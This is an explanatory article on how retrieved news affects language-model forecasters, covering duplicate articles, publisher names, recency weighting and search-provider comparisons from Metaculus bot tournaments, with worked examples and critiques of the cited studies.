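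The calibrated version did much better than the ordinary one, and Lu and Zhang attribute the improvement to its prompt. But the calibrated version also had a stricter filter and read fewer articles, so any of the three changes could have helped.

None of these systems forecast well. The constant forecast of 15% beat them all, although it had the benefit of hindsight, because nobody knew the share of Yes answers in advance. Answering 30% to every question would also have beaten them all, with a score of 0.150. The questions were fairly predictable, since the market price scored 0.074. So the experiment shows what moves a weak forecaster, and a better one might react differently.

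### Is it the number of articles?

The average forecast was 20% when the search found no articles and 46% when it found three to five. Lu and Zhang call this an optimism bias that grows with the number of documents.

Part of the rise from 20% to 46% may only reflect differences between the questions. Events that nobody writes about are often unlikely, and a forecaster with no access to the news might rate them lower too. Qwen without retrieval averaged 33% over all the questions, well above the 20% for questions on which the search found nothing. This suggests that those events seemed less likely to begin with, though the model could also have taken the empty result as a sign that nothing was happening. If the events with more coverage also happened more often, some of the rise was correct, but Lu and Zhang don't report how often they happened. The rise can't all have been correct, since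 ordinary Qwen's forecasts with retrieval averaged 49% and only 15% of the events happened.

A better comparison keeps the questions the same and changes the articles. As a placebo, Lu and Zhang added five articles per question that were meant to give equal weight to both sides. The average forecast rose by 3.6 percentage points for ordinary Qwen, 7.0 for calibrated Qwen and 2.9 for Hermes, and all three models' Brier scores got worse.

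The rise is small, but chance doesn't explain it. When Lu and Zhang ran ordinary Qwen twice on the same articles, a typical forecast moved by 6 points. These random movements go in both directions and mostly cancel over 500 questions, leaving an error of well under a point in the average.

The increase may not come from the number of articles alone. An article that gives both sides equal weight suggests a probability of about 50%, which could raise calibrated Qwen's forecast from 39%. That explanation works poorly for ordinary Qwen, which was already at 49%. Some of the placebo articles may also have leaned toward Yes. The one Lu and Zhang print is an invented story for a question on whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent, and it opens with doubts about the company's finances.

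Articles that all pointed to Yes had a much larger effect. One such article raised ordinary Qwen's average forecast by 13 points, five raised it by about 21, and ten by 27. The rise from 49% to 62% after one article corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.7. Full double counting would treat ten articles as independent evidence of that strength and take the forecast above 99%, but it reached only about 76%. Even this small model doesn't seem to multiply the odds anew for each article, although averages over many questions can hide large movements on a few.

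The effect of the added articles also varied with their rank in the search results. In the runs with five added articles, the forecast rose by 26 points when one of them ranked first and by 8 points when the best of them ranked between 7th and 20th. It hardly moved when the search returned none of them. Factors other than rank may explain these differences, because the ranks weren't assigned at random. The search ranks articles by their similarity to the query, so the top article probably also bore more directly on the question. And on a question with little other coverage, an added article ranks first more easily and makes up a larger share of what the model reads.

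### Does it matter who published the article?

Lu and Zhang labeled the same articles with three kinds of publisher. The forecast rose by 21.5 points with the names of major news agencies, 21.2 with those of obscure websites, and 21.4 with those of the most frequent outlets in the archive. They conclude that the model ignores where an article comes from.

A simpler explanation may be that the model didn't see the outlet's name when it made the forecast. The forecasting step works from summaries, and the prompt for writing them asks for observations, data and analysis but doesn't mention the publisher. A system whose summaries leave out the name would still give a blog's rumour as much weight as a news agency's report, but adding the name to each summary might be enough to change that.

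Other experiments suggest that source names do affect models' answers in some conditions. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models contradictory claims, and they consistently favored the one from the more credible source. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference, and instructions in the prompt didn't fully prevent the reversal. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a message's claimed source affects how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing confirms that the message came from that source.

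Metales and colleagues, whose result is closer to Lu and Zhang's, found that attributing three reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News didn't make any of four models more likely to accept them. When the three texts were identical, two of the models were less likely to accept them, perhaps because rival news organizations don't normally publish the same words. A source's reputation may matter mainly when another source disagrees, which doesn't happen when a forecaster reads five copies of the same rumour.

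### Do larger models count copies?

Metales and colleagues tested this directly with false claims about invented people, which no model could check from memory. The table shows how often each model accepted these claims as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 97% |
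| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. That may not be a mistake, because different wordings could mean separate reporting. When a note said that the three reports were rewrites of one story, its acceptance rate fell to 36%.

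Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when told in a note that three identical copies came from one wire story. It accepted none of the claims, including the true ones, though it had accepted claims 64% of the time when given a single report with no note. Three copies of a story should count as much as one, but the model seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false.

Newer models can avoid these errors when given full information. Shao and colleagues told each model how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly they were correlated, then asked for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly correctly. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies as 2.9 independent reports, while GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error and stayed too close to the prior.

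The best models can do this arithmetic, but Shao's experiment doesn't test whether they notice that two reports share a source, which is probably harder in practice. News articles don't include correlation coefficients, and an article that quotes an anonymous official often gives no sign that the same official spoke to another paper.

Tests on ordinary questions give mixed results. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Paraphrases of a single document reversed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, and distinct documents did so in 63% to 68%. But when the answer changed, it took more paraphrases than distinct documents to change it, so a paraphrase wasn't simply more persuasive than a distinct document.

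Naphade also gave the models all the documents for each question, with about as many for Yes as for No. The average probability of Yes rose by 8 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 6 points for one with 32 billion, but by less than a point for one with 70 billion. This resembles Lu and Zhang's placebo result. The largest model hardly responded to documents at all, which is also a flaw in a forecaster, so its small increase is weak evidence that larger models are less prone to the effect. Many more of the strong documents supported Yes than No (1,019 against 394), so some of the increase may have been justified.

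*CUE-R* (2026) found that adding a copy of one passage left most answers unchanged, even with a model of 8 billion parameters. But it used only 60 factual questions, and repeating a fact doesn't make it more useful to a model that has already found it. Repetition could change a forecast more than it changes a factual answer.

None of these experiments measured whether heavier coverage raises a frontier model's forecasts. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) comes closer. It reports that one additional genuine article changed about a fifth of the decisions made by models including GPT-5.6, but it doesn't report whether the changes favoured Yes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier models up to 512,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of material, and many barely beat simple baselines on the tasks related to forecasting. But the material for the news questions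 included worked examples from other questions, so a longer input didn't mean heavier coverage of one event.

More news doesn't always make a small model's forecasts worse. In the test by Chandak and colleagues, retrieved passages greatly improved the forecasts of even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Their questions were open-ended, so the model had no "Yes" to favor, which may be why the bias that Lu and Zhang found didn't prevent the improvement.

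### Judging each article separately

Lu and Zhang tried to reduce the harm by having ordinary Qwen make a separate forecast from each article and one without any, then taking the median. With only real news in the archive, this improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. The same model scored a much better 0.159 without any articles, so reading many articles together explains only part of the harm. The rest may come from how the model reads each article, because if the separate forecasts are all too high, their median will be too.

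The median works well when articles are copies. If five articles repeat the rumour about the chief executive, each leads to a forecast of 35%, and the median is also 35%. But if the five articles came from independent sources, the correct forecast would be 98%, and the median would still be 35% because it doesn't add up the evidence. Copies can also outweigh other evidence. If two more articles each support a forecast below 10%, the five copies keep the median at 35%.

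*LEAP* describes a method that judges each piece of evidence separately and then combines the judgments. The model first estimates a prior without seeing the evidence. It then reads each item alone and rates how strongly it supports each possible answer. A program converts these ratings into likelihoods and combines them with the prior using Bayes' theorem. To avoid double counting, the model also names the source behind each item, and the program keeps one item per source. A user can remove an article and see exactly how much the forecast changes.

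Given the same evidence, this method beat a single pass over all of it on most measures of accuracy and calibration. These are the developers' own results, on a benchmark that mixes forecasting with other search tasks. The grouping also depends on the source information in each article. If a newspaper reprints an agency story without crediting the agency, a model that sees only that article may count it as a separate source.

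Keeping only one item per source can worsen forecasts when the items aren't exact copies. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were fully correlated, the instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's expected Brier score by 0.030. When the reports shared a source but had independent errors, it worsened the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044, because both models had weighed all the reports correctly without it and now had to discard some.

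Removing repeated reports has a better trade-off when their text is nearly identical. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of reports in which each false claim arrived with ten copies. They used a program to detect groups of copies and showed the models one report from each group. The share of false claims that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points.

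*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that any way of handling syndicated stories, including doing nothing about duplicates, implies a rule for how much each source counts. If a system passes every copy to the model, a source's influence can grow with the number of newspapers that reprint it.

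## What does a preference for recent news do to a forecast?

Newspapers mostly report change, and a search that favours recent articles makes those reports even more prominent. Favouring recent articles can help because one new fact can settle a question. In the example from Alur and colleagues, Elon Musk's announcement of an early-July release for Grok 4 all but settled whether the model would come out in 2025, and the market resolved Yes on 22 July. A system that ranked a year of articles about Grok by relevance alone could easily have missed the announcement.

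But the announcement was informative partly because Musk controlled the release and the question allowed almost six months for it, so even a long delay would have ended in a Yes. On a question about a release by 5 July, the same announcement would have been much weaker evidence. A recent date mainly makes it less likely that later events have made an article outdated. If nothing relevant has changed since an old article was published, it is as useful as a new one.

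### Where the preference enters

The strictest form of a preference for recent news is a date filter. Halawi's system ignores anything published before the question opened, and Lu and Zhang searched only the last 60 days. Yen and colleagues used news from 1 to 24 May 2026 for questions that resolved a week after the question set came out. A few weeks of news may be enough for a question that resolves in a week, but not for one about a lawsuit that began three years ago.

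A short window can also leave a gap between the end of the model's training data and the start of the news. Suppose OpenAI's o3, whose knowledge cutoff is 31 May 2024, had made a forecast on 15 August 2025 from the last 60 days of news. It would have known almost nothing about the year before mid-June 2025, except what recent articles mentioned. Wang and colleagues built an archive of 20 million news documents for *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. The archive starts on 1 September 2025, but they added 684 saved versions of Wikipedia articles, which can cover earlier history.

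Ranking can have a similar effect without any filter. If a news service lists the latest stories first and the system takes the first ten, all ten can come from one busy day. Yen and colleagues avoid this within their window by taking the same number of articles from each day.

Some systems instead use a score that fades with age. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), on predicting share prices from news, includes this factor in each article's weight:

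recency weight = λ^d

Here d is the article's age in trading days and λ is a number below 1, which is lower for short-term predictions. If λ is 0.9, an article keeps 35% of its weight after 10 trading days and 0.2% after 60. If λ is 0.99, it keeps 90% after 10 days and 55% after 60. A small change in λ can therefore determine whether last quarter's news has much effect on the forecast.

The preference can also be part of the prompt. Ye and colleagues instruct their agent to give the most weight to recent, direct and high-quality evidence, but to move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies.

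### A recency weight learned from human forecasters

Yan, Seraj and colleagues (2023), in *AutoCast++*, tried to measure how much recency should count. Their system is now mainly of historical interest, since the model that made the forecasts was a small one that they had trained on past questions. They had the human crowd's forecasts for each question at many dates, and used these to rank articles. A keyword search found 50 articles per question, and the ten with the highest scores went to the model:

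score = relevance × recency weight

For relevance, GPT-3.5 rated each article several times from 0 to 4, and the system divided the average by 4. The recency weight came from how much the crowd improved between one article and the next:

recency weight = (crowd's probability for the correct answer at the later article − at the earlier article) / time between the two articles

Yan and colleagues scaled time to run from 0 when a question opens to 1 when it closes, and averaged the result over all questions. The crowd's forecasts usually improved fastest near the close, so articles from that period got the highest weights.

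A preference for recent news can correct a poor relevance rating. One question, open from 19 February to 1 May 2021, was whether Apple would release an iMac with its own processor that year. An article from 25 March about code names in test software got a 4 every time, for a relevance of 1. An article from 14 April, which gave the date of Apple's next product event, averaged 2.4, for a relevance of 0.6. The April article is arguably the better evidence, and it would rank higher if its recency weight were more than 1.67 times that of the March article.

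The method assumes that the crowd improved because of the newest article, but forecasters also read other things and learn from the passage of time. If a minister is still in office three days before the deadline, the crowd will rightly give a resignation a low probability, even without a new article. The method also uses one curve for every question, so an old article loses as much weight on a slow court case as on a hurricane.

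The curve also depends on what information the crowd already had near the close. Yan and colleagues' main example asks how many Atlantic hurricanes would reach Category 4 or above between 5 July and 30 November 2019. Their system selected articles from the last week of November, including a 29 November review of the season that named two Category 5 hurricanes, and the correct answer was two. Reading that article is closer to looking up the result than to forecasting it. In July, a forecaster would have needed the counts from earlier seasons, and the crowd's improvement in November doesn't show how much those counts help.

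Adding the recency weight to the relevance ranking raised accuracy from 64.7% to 65.8% on 775 yes-or-no questions and from 39.8% to 42.4% on 176 multiple-choice questions. That is about nine and five more correct answers, which could be chance. The relevance ranking alone had raised accuracy more, from 62.1% to 64.7% on the yes-or-no questions and from 29.6% to 39.8% on the multiple-choice questions.

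### Six subjects, with and without news

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (November 2025), Karkar and Chopra tested how reading recent news affects a model's forecasts. They took 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, 25 on each of six subjects, all from January to July 2025. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question once without news, then again with up to ten news excerpts, which the search service Exa found using the question's text. The excerpts were supposed to date from before the question was created, but some later ones got through, and Karkar and Chopra removed those they found.

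The table shows the share of questions with the right yes-or-no answer. We calculated the averages from the paper's results for each model.

| Subject | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
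| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |

News helped in finance and sports and hurt in entertainment and technology. Across all subjects, average accuracy barely changed, falling from 63.7% to 62.2%. But GPT-5 did at least as well with news as without it in every subject, and its overall accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66%, while the other three models got worse. Stronger models may make better use of recent news, but GPT-5's gain is only five questions out of 150. Within a subject, one question changes accuracy by 4 percentage points, so the differences between subjects are also uncertain.

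The paper's Brier scores are harder to trust. On geopolitics questions without news, the paper reports an accuracy of 88% and a Brier score of 0.40 for GPT-4.1. But a forecaster that gets 88% of questions right can't score worse than 0.34 if its probabilities are always on the same side of 50% as its answers. Some scores may be wrong because the model's confidence in a No was used as its probability of a Yes.

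Karkar and Chopra identify three ways in which news led models astray, each with an example.

**Recency bias.** On 11 June 2025, a model had to forecast whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, it gave a probability of 34%. After reading that the index had returned to 6,000 and that analysts had raised their year-end targets, it gave 54%. The index was not above 6,050 on that date. Karkar and Chopra conclude that the latest headlines had dominated the forecast.

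The model's written reasoning suggests a different error. Without news, it lacked the level of the index and estimated a chance of 50–65% if the index had already reached 6,000. The news gave roughly that level, so the forecast of 54% was consistent with the earlier reasoning. The error was in estimating a 45–55% chance of a 0.8% rise in two trading days. If daily movements average zero and have a standard deviation of 1%, the chance is about 29%. A table of past two-day movements would have helped, but a search for recent news is unlikely to find one.

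One example of **rumour anchoring** is a forecast of whether tariffs on China would rise above 150% by the end of June 2025. According to the paper's main text, headlines from late April and May about a likely increase changed the model's answer from No to Yes. In the appendix, however, the answer remains No and the probability of Yes rises from 12% to 42%. The question in the appendix is dated 11 April, so headlines from May would be leakage. The articles in the appendix also report that tariffs were already as high as 145%. That would justify some increase in the forecast, because one more small rise could have pushed them above 150%.

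In one example of definition drift, a model was asked "Will MATS applications open in March?" Without news, it took the question to be about an academic programme and gave 58%. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which shares the acronym, and the forecast fell to 35%. The applications did open in March. The mix-up happened because the trucking show is popular, but a preference for recent news can make such a mistake more likely, since coverage of the show peaks around its date in late March.

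The paper doesn't report how often each failure occurred, and its examples were selected from cases in which the news made the forecast worse. The examples show how recent articles can mislead a model, but not that such articles usually do.

### What a search for the latest news leaves out

The S&P 500 forecast lacked a base rate. Recent-first retrieval can also miss slow trends, scheduled procedures and earlier episodes of the same story. Suppose someone asks a model on 1 November whether a new metro line will open by 31 December. A search of October's news finds the mayor riding a test train and promising that the line will open on time. It misses these older facts:

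| Kind of evidence | What the search misses | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Three of twelve similar lines opened by the date that officials were still promising two months earlier | A study from 2023 |
| Slow trend | The line needs 90 drivers; it had 40 in March, 52 in June and 64 in September | Three quarterly reports |
| Scheduled procedure | The safety authority began a review that takes at least 120 days | A notice from 15 September |
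| Earlier episode | The mayor made the same promise last November, and the opening slipped | News from a year ago |

The safety notice nearly settles the question, because the review can't end before 13 January, but the notice is just two weeks too old for the search to return. The number of drivers is just as discouraging, since at four more per month the line will have 76 by December. No single report shows this trend, so a search that returns only the newest report would miss it.

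With a score that fades as articles age, the safety notice could still be selected, but the mayor's earlier promise probably couldn't. If the score halves every 30 days, a year-old article needs to be about 4,600 times as relevant as one from today to rank equally, which is impossible on a relevance scale from 1 to 6.

### How fast should news lose weight?

Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, derive the rate at which a measurement should lose weight from how quickly the thing itself changes. They consider a quantity that moves at random but tends to return to a long-run average. If κ is the speed of that return, then:

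information left in an old measurement ∝ e^(−2κ × age)

A reported share price should count for less soon after it is published, but a fact that doesn't change, such as a person's blood type, should keep its full weight however old the report is.

The same model of change shows why the history matters even when the newest measurement is correct. The best forecast is:

long-run average + (latest value − long-run average) × e^(−κ × time ahead)

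Suppose a president's approval rating averages 45% over the long run and has just reached 53%, and that half of any gap between the rating and its average usually disappears in 20 days. The best forecast is 51.7% for five days ahead but 46% for 60 days ahead. For the longer forecast, the average matters far more than this week's rating. This week's articles will all mention the 53% but may omit the long-run average.

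Real events don't always return to an average. After a change of government, for example, older figures may be misleading. A forecaster needs to know whether the latest news reflects a temporary change or a lasting one, which is another reason to read about what came before.

Syed and colleagues tested recency on two databases of political events. The task was to fill in the missing part of a dated event record. A system scores 1 for a record if it ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

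| Database | Dates ignored | Recency only | Fading score, best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 0.556 | 0.542 | 0.608 |
| GDELT | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.293 |

Ranking articles by recency alone did worse than ignoring dates. The best results came from a score that reflected an article's content and fell as the article aged. The best rate of decline varied with the type of event. In GDELT, it was twice as high for reducing diplomatic relations as for making public statements. The gains may be overstated if Syed and colleagues used the test results to choose the rates, but that choice doesn't affect the finding that ranking by recency alone did harm.

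The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 897 questions about the news. The answers were already known, so this did not test forecasting. Accuracy was 45.0% when the search ignored dates and 38.1% when it favoured recent articles. It was highest, at 48.8%, when the search favoured articles from close to the time that the question was about, although the researchers had to supply that time. Forecasting questions are about the future, so no article can come from the right time. But the closest match may be the same season in earlier years, as with the bot that had to forecast the US Supreme Court's spring cases and found only annual totals.

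### Do models themselves prefer newer dates?

A model might favor newer articles even if the search treats old and new ones alike. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance to a search query. They then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank the passages again. The new top ten passages were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer than the original top ten, depending on the model and the set of queries.

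That is a small shift, since a model that ranked only by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer. Some of the shift may not come from a preference for new dates. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so even a random reordering would tend to bring in newer passages.

Fang and colleagues' other test is more convincing. They took pairs of equally relevant passages, then added a 1980 date to the one the model preferred and a 2025 date to the other. This reversed up to a quarter of the choices. Both tests measured which passages the models preferred, not their forecasts, and the models were from 2023 and 2024. Larger models were generally less affected in the ranking test, so current ones may be less affected still. A preference for newer passages could matter for forecasting systems that show the model a date next to each preview, as Ye and colleagues' does, because the model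 might open the newer article even when the older one is just as useful.

Models can give too much weight to recent numbers even without search. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B forecast stock returns for large US companies from past returns. The model tended to expect recent gains and losses to continue. If a forecasting model treats news the same way, it will expect a good week to continue, and a search that returns only that week's news will give it no earlier news to correct the mistake.

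### Can a prompt make up for the missing history?

Many forecasting prompts are designed to keep models from giving recent events too much weight. The bots that Metaculus runs in its own forecasting tournaments all use one standard prompt. After a space for a long news summary, it lists four things the model must write down before answering: the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a way the answer could be No and a way it could be Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly.

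This reminder is good general advice, since most forecasting questions resolve No. But its effect is hard to measure. The bots that Metaculus compares all use the same prompt, so differences in their scores can't show how much the reminder helps. The calibrated forecaster that Lu and Zhang tested had a similar reminder, but it also differed in other ways. It still did worse than the same model without any articles.

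A reminder about the status quo can lower forecasts that are too high, but it doesn't give the model the information to decide how far to lower each one. Suppose recent headlines lead a model to forecast 50% on two questions, when the full evidence supports 5% on one and 40% on the other. The reminder lowers both forecasts to 25%. The average error, measured as the expected Brier score above the ideal, falls from 0.106 to 0.031, but the forecast on the second question is now worse than before. The model would need the two base rates to treat the questions differently.

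The model may remember some of the missing history from training, and the prompt may lead it to use what it remembers. It could plausibly remember how often US presidents win re-election, but is much less likely to remember the number of drivers on a metro line. In the system Alur and colleagues describe, a supervisor searches again when forecasts disagree. They report that its useful queries often look up a base rate, which suggests that the first round of searches often fails to establish one.

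The reminder can even make a forecast worse if the model misunderstands the status quo. Suppose a two-year-old law ends a fuel-tax cut on 30 June, so the tax will rise unless parliament acts. The question is whether the tax will rise by 1 July, and recent articles cover only the government's talks about extending the cut. A model that hasn't seen the law may assume that the tax will stay the same if parliament does nothing, and so put extra weight on No.

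## Does it matter which search provider or news source is used?

Most forecasting systems use a commercial search service, and these services differ considerably. A search of recent news would probably miss a two-year-old fuel tax law, but a general web search might find it on the parliament's website.

| Service | What it returns | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| News service, such as AskNews | News articles or summaries of them | Statistics, court lists and other pages that aren't news |
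| General web search, such as Brave or Exa | Links with excerpts from the pages | Facts outside the excerpts, text behind paywalls |
| Answer service, such as Perplexity's Sonar models | A written answer with links to its sources | Whatever the model that wrote the answer left out |

When a forecasting model uses an answer service, a second model first reads the pages and selects what to pass on. That selection can influence the forecast, and the second model can also introduce mistakes. A bot maker's blog post, *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice*, argues that AI forecasters generally reason well and that their major weakness is making up facts. If the answer service makes up a fact, the forecasting model may be unable to detect the error.

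Providers of the same type also differ in how much text they return. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, ran one agent on the same 100 questions with three web search services, each returning up to ten results per search. Before the agent opened any page, Brave had given it an average of about 9,000 tokens of search results per question, Tavily 5,900 and Firecrawl 3,000.

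Coverage matters too, since no query can find a newspaper that the provider doesn't index. A provider licensed by a publisher can supply the full text of a paywalled article, while one without a licence may have only the opening paragraph or another outlet's account of the story. Some publishers also block AI companies' crawlers, so a well-known newspaper can be missing from one service and prominent in another.

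### Live comparisons at Metaculus

Some of the bots that Metaculus runs in its tournaments use the same forecasting model but different search services. Metaculus compares them by peer score, which measures accuracy relative to other forecasters on the same questions. A positive score is better than average.

Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports the first comparison, made in the first quarter of 2025 on 409 scored questions. Three bots made their forecasts with OpenAI's o1, one using research from AskNews, one from Perplexity and one from Exa. The AskNews bot did best, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On the 48 yes-or-no questions that professional forecasters also answered, the Perplexity bot came sixth among all the bots and professionals, apparently ahead of the AskNews bot.

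The bots differed in more than their search provider. For Exa, GPT-4o chose the queries and filters and summarized the results, so a poor score could have been due to GPT-4o rather than Exa. Perplexity received only the text of the question, but in the second quarter Metaculus gave it and similar services the full question data.

That quarter had 348 questions, and the best provider depended on the forecasting model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AskNews came first and Perplexity's Sonar-Reasoning-Pro second. With DeepSeek-R1, two Perplexity models finished ahead of AskNews. Most of the intervals overlapped heavily. The fuller question data may have helped Perplexity, but it can't explain why the order differed between the two forecasting models in the same quarter.

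In May 2026 Metaculus published *Does Your Bot's Search Provider Matter?*, an analysis of those two quarters and fall 2025. According to a summary by Metaculus (2026), no provider had a significant advantage, and the winner changed from season to season. This is weak evidence that the providers are equally good, because even a provider with a 60% chance of winning each season would win all three only 22% of the time.

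The spring 2026 tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April and had 297 scored questions. Eleven bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups. Metaculus reports an average peer score of 3.47 for the bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro (95% interval −2.04 to 8.99) and 3.23 for the bot with AskNews (−0.29 to 6.76). The AskNews bot scored higher than eight of the others, and its interval didn't overlap with those of three of the eight: two with Exa setups and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google search.

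Metaculus concludes that any differences could be noise. That is clearly true of the top two setups, but less clearly of the three whose 95% intervals don't overlap with that of AskNews. When two 95% intervals of similar width don't overlap, the difference has a p-value of about 0.006 or less. If all eleven bots were equally good, we would expect fewer than one of their 55 pairs to differ this much. However, all three differences involve AskNews, so one lucky season for that bot could have produced them all.

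### How large a difference could the test have missed?

One of the eight setups that AskNews beat used no research, yet its interval still overlapped with that of AskNews. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so without search it had no information about the year before the tournament. In Bridgewater's live test, removing search made the forecasts far worse. The Metaculus comparison doesn't clearly show that search helps, so it is unlikely to show that one provider is better than another.

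Judging by the intervals, the tournament had little statistical power to distinguish between bots. If the scores of the top two bots are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so it would have to be about 6.5 points to be statistically significant. That is more than the 5.4 points between first and twelfth place in Metaculus's ranking of its own bots. The tournament would need about 6,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

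A question-by-question comparison of the bots would be more precise, because both do worse on the same questions and that shared variation would cancel out. Metaculus doesn't report one for the spring.

These bots also search only once before forecasting, so their results are weak evidence of how the providers would compare in agentic search. Unique's *Improving web search quality by switching to Brave or Perplexity* suggests that the gaps would shrink. In this software company's own test, an assistant that saw only search excerpts scored 94.3% with Perplexity and 59.3% with Google Custom Search. When it could rewrite its queries and open pages, it scored 93.3% and 88.0%. Bridgewater's two unnamed providers still differed with agentic search, though Bridgewater's own news collection may account for some of the difference.

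### Do bots with more sources do better?

The best bots of spring 2026 came close to the professionals. On 99 shared questions, Metaculus compared the combined forecast of ten leading bots with that of ten professionals. For a question that resolved Yes, the bots' score was:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave 80% to the correct answer, a score of −1.25 would mean the bots gave it 79%, and the interval would correspond to a range of 76% to 82%. In the second quarter of 2025, the average had been −20.03, equivalent to about 65%. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

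The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, used AskNews, two Perplexity models and GPT-5's web search, and took screenshots of the pages that would settle each question. Metaculus's own best bot, which used only AskNews, came 18th out of 173. But the two bots also differed in other ways, and Metaculus does not credit any one part of GreeneiBot2 for its success.

After the fall 2025 tournament, 39 bot developers, including 29 prize winners, described their systems in a survey (grace_mclain, 2026, *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*). Metaculus' newsletter, *FutureEval*, summarized the results as "Breadth is the predictor." Metaculus reports that the number of research sources correlated with the total score at r = 0.42. Winners used 1.75 sources on average, compared with 1.00 for the others.

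The correlation was weaker in spring 2026. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* reports r = 0.19 (p = 0.23) for the 42 surveyed bots that had forecast at least 100 questions. But the two seasons' correlations don't differ significantly, so the drop doesn't show that extra sources had stopped helping. With so few bots, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 0.12 to 0.65 for the fall and −0.12 to 0.47 for the spring.

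The fall and spring figures also use different scores. The fall figure uses the total, which rewards a bot for answering more questions as well as for accuracy. A careful developer is likely both to add sources and to fix the crashes that make a bot miss questions. Missed questions matter less in the spring figure, which uses the average.

Neither survey can separate the effect of the sources from the effect of the developers' effort and spending. In the fall, winners made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the lower half of the winners spent $0.50. A developer with a larger budget can buy more searches, a better forecasting model and more forecasts to average, and any of these could raise the score.

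In the spring, hours of development correlated with score at 0.32. Suppose that they also correlated with the number of sources at 0.6, a figure that the survey doesn't report. If extra sources had no effect at all, the two would still correlate with each other:

correlation between sources and score = 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.19

That matches the spring result exactly, although the 0.6 is a guess. Budget could explain the fall result in this way, but development time can't, because it hardly correlated with score that season (r = 0.08).

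The correlations for particular providers aren't reliable either. In the spring, use of AskNews correlated with score at 0.06, Perplexity at −0.11, Exa at −0.20 and OpenAI's web search at 0.27. Web scraping, in which a bot reads pages directly, had a correlation of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.032. But Metaculus tested 33 features, so one or two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and no result was significant after it adjusted for this. Prize winners were also overrepresented because they had to complete the survey. They made up 62% of the respondents but only 28% of the participants.

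An experiment would settle this better than another survey. A developer could run one bot, randomly assign it one, two or three providers for each question, and keep everything else the same.

### Equal scores with different evidence

*Automated Oracle*, a blog post on forecasting agents, infers from the Metaculus results that the source of the articles matters less than what a system does with them. This may be true of average accuracy, but two providers with equal averages can still lead a model to very different forecasts if they miss evidence on different questions.

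In an invented example, the full evidence supports a forecast of 20% on each of two questions. Only provider A has the key article on the first question, and only provider B has the key article on the second. The model forecasts 50% on a question when it doesn't see the key article.

| What the model uses | First question | Second question | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 20% | 50% | 0.205 |
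| Provider B | 50% | 20% | 0.205 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 35% | 35% | 0.183 |
| Articles from both providers | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |

A tournament would correctly rank A and B as equal, but someone who cares about the first question would get a forecast of 20% or 50% depending on which provider the developer chose.

Selvam and Ghosh found this pattern in question answering. They used the same GPT-5.4 agent, prompt and page-reading tool for every question, and changed only the search service. The 100 questions came from SealQA-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions for which search results often conflict or don't help. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged whether each search result or opened page supported the correct answer. Its judgments matched a human check in 94% of clear cases.

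| Out of 100 questions | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Agent saw support for the correct answer | 33 | 24 | 19 |
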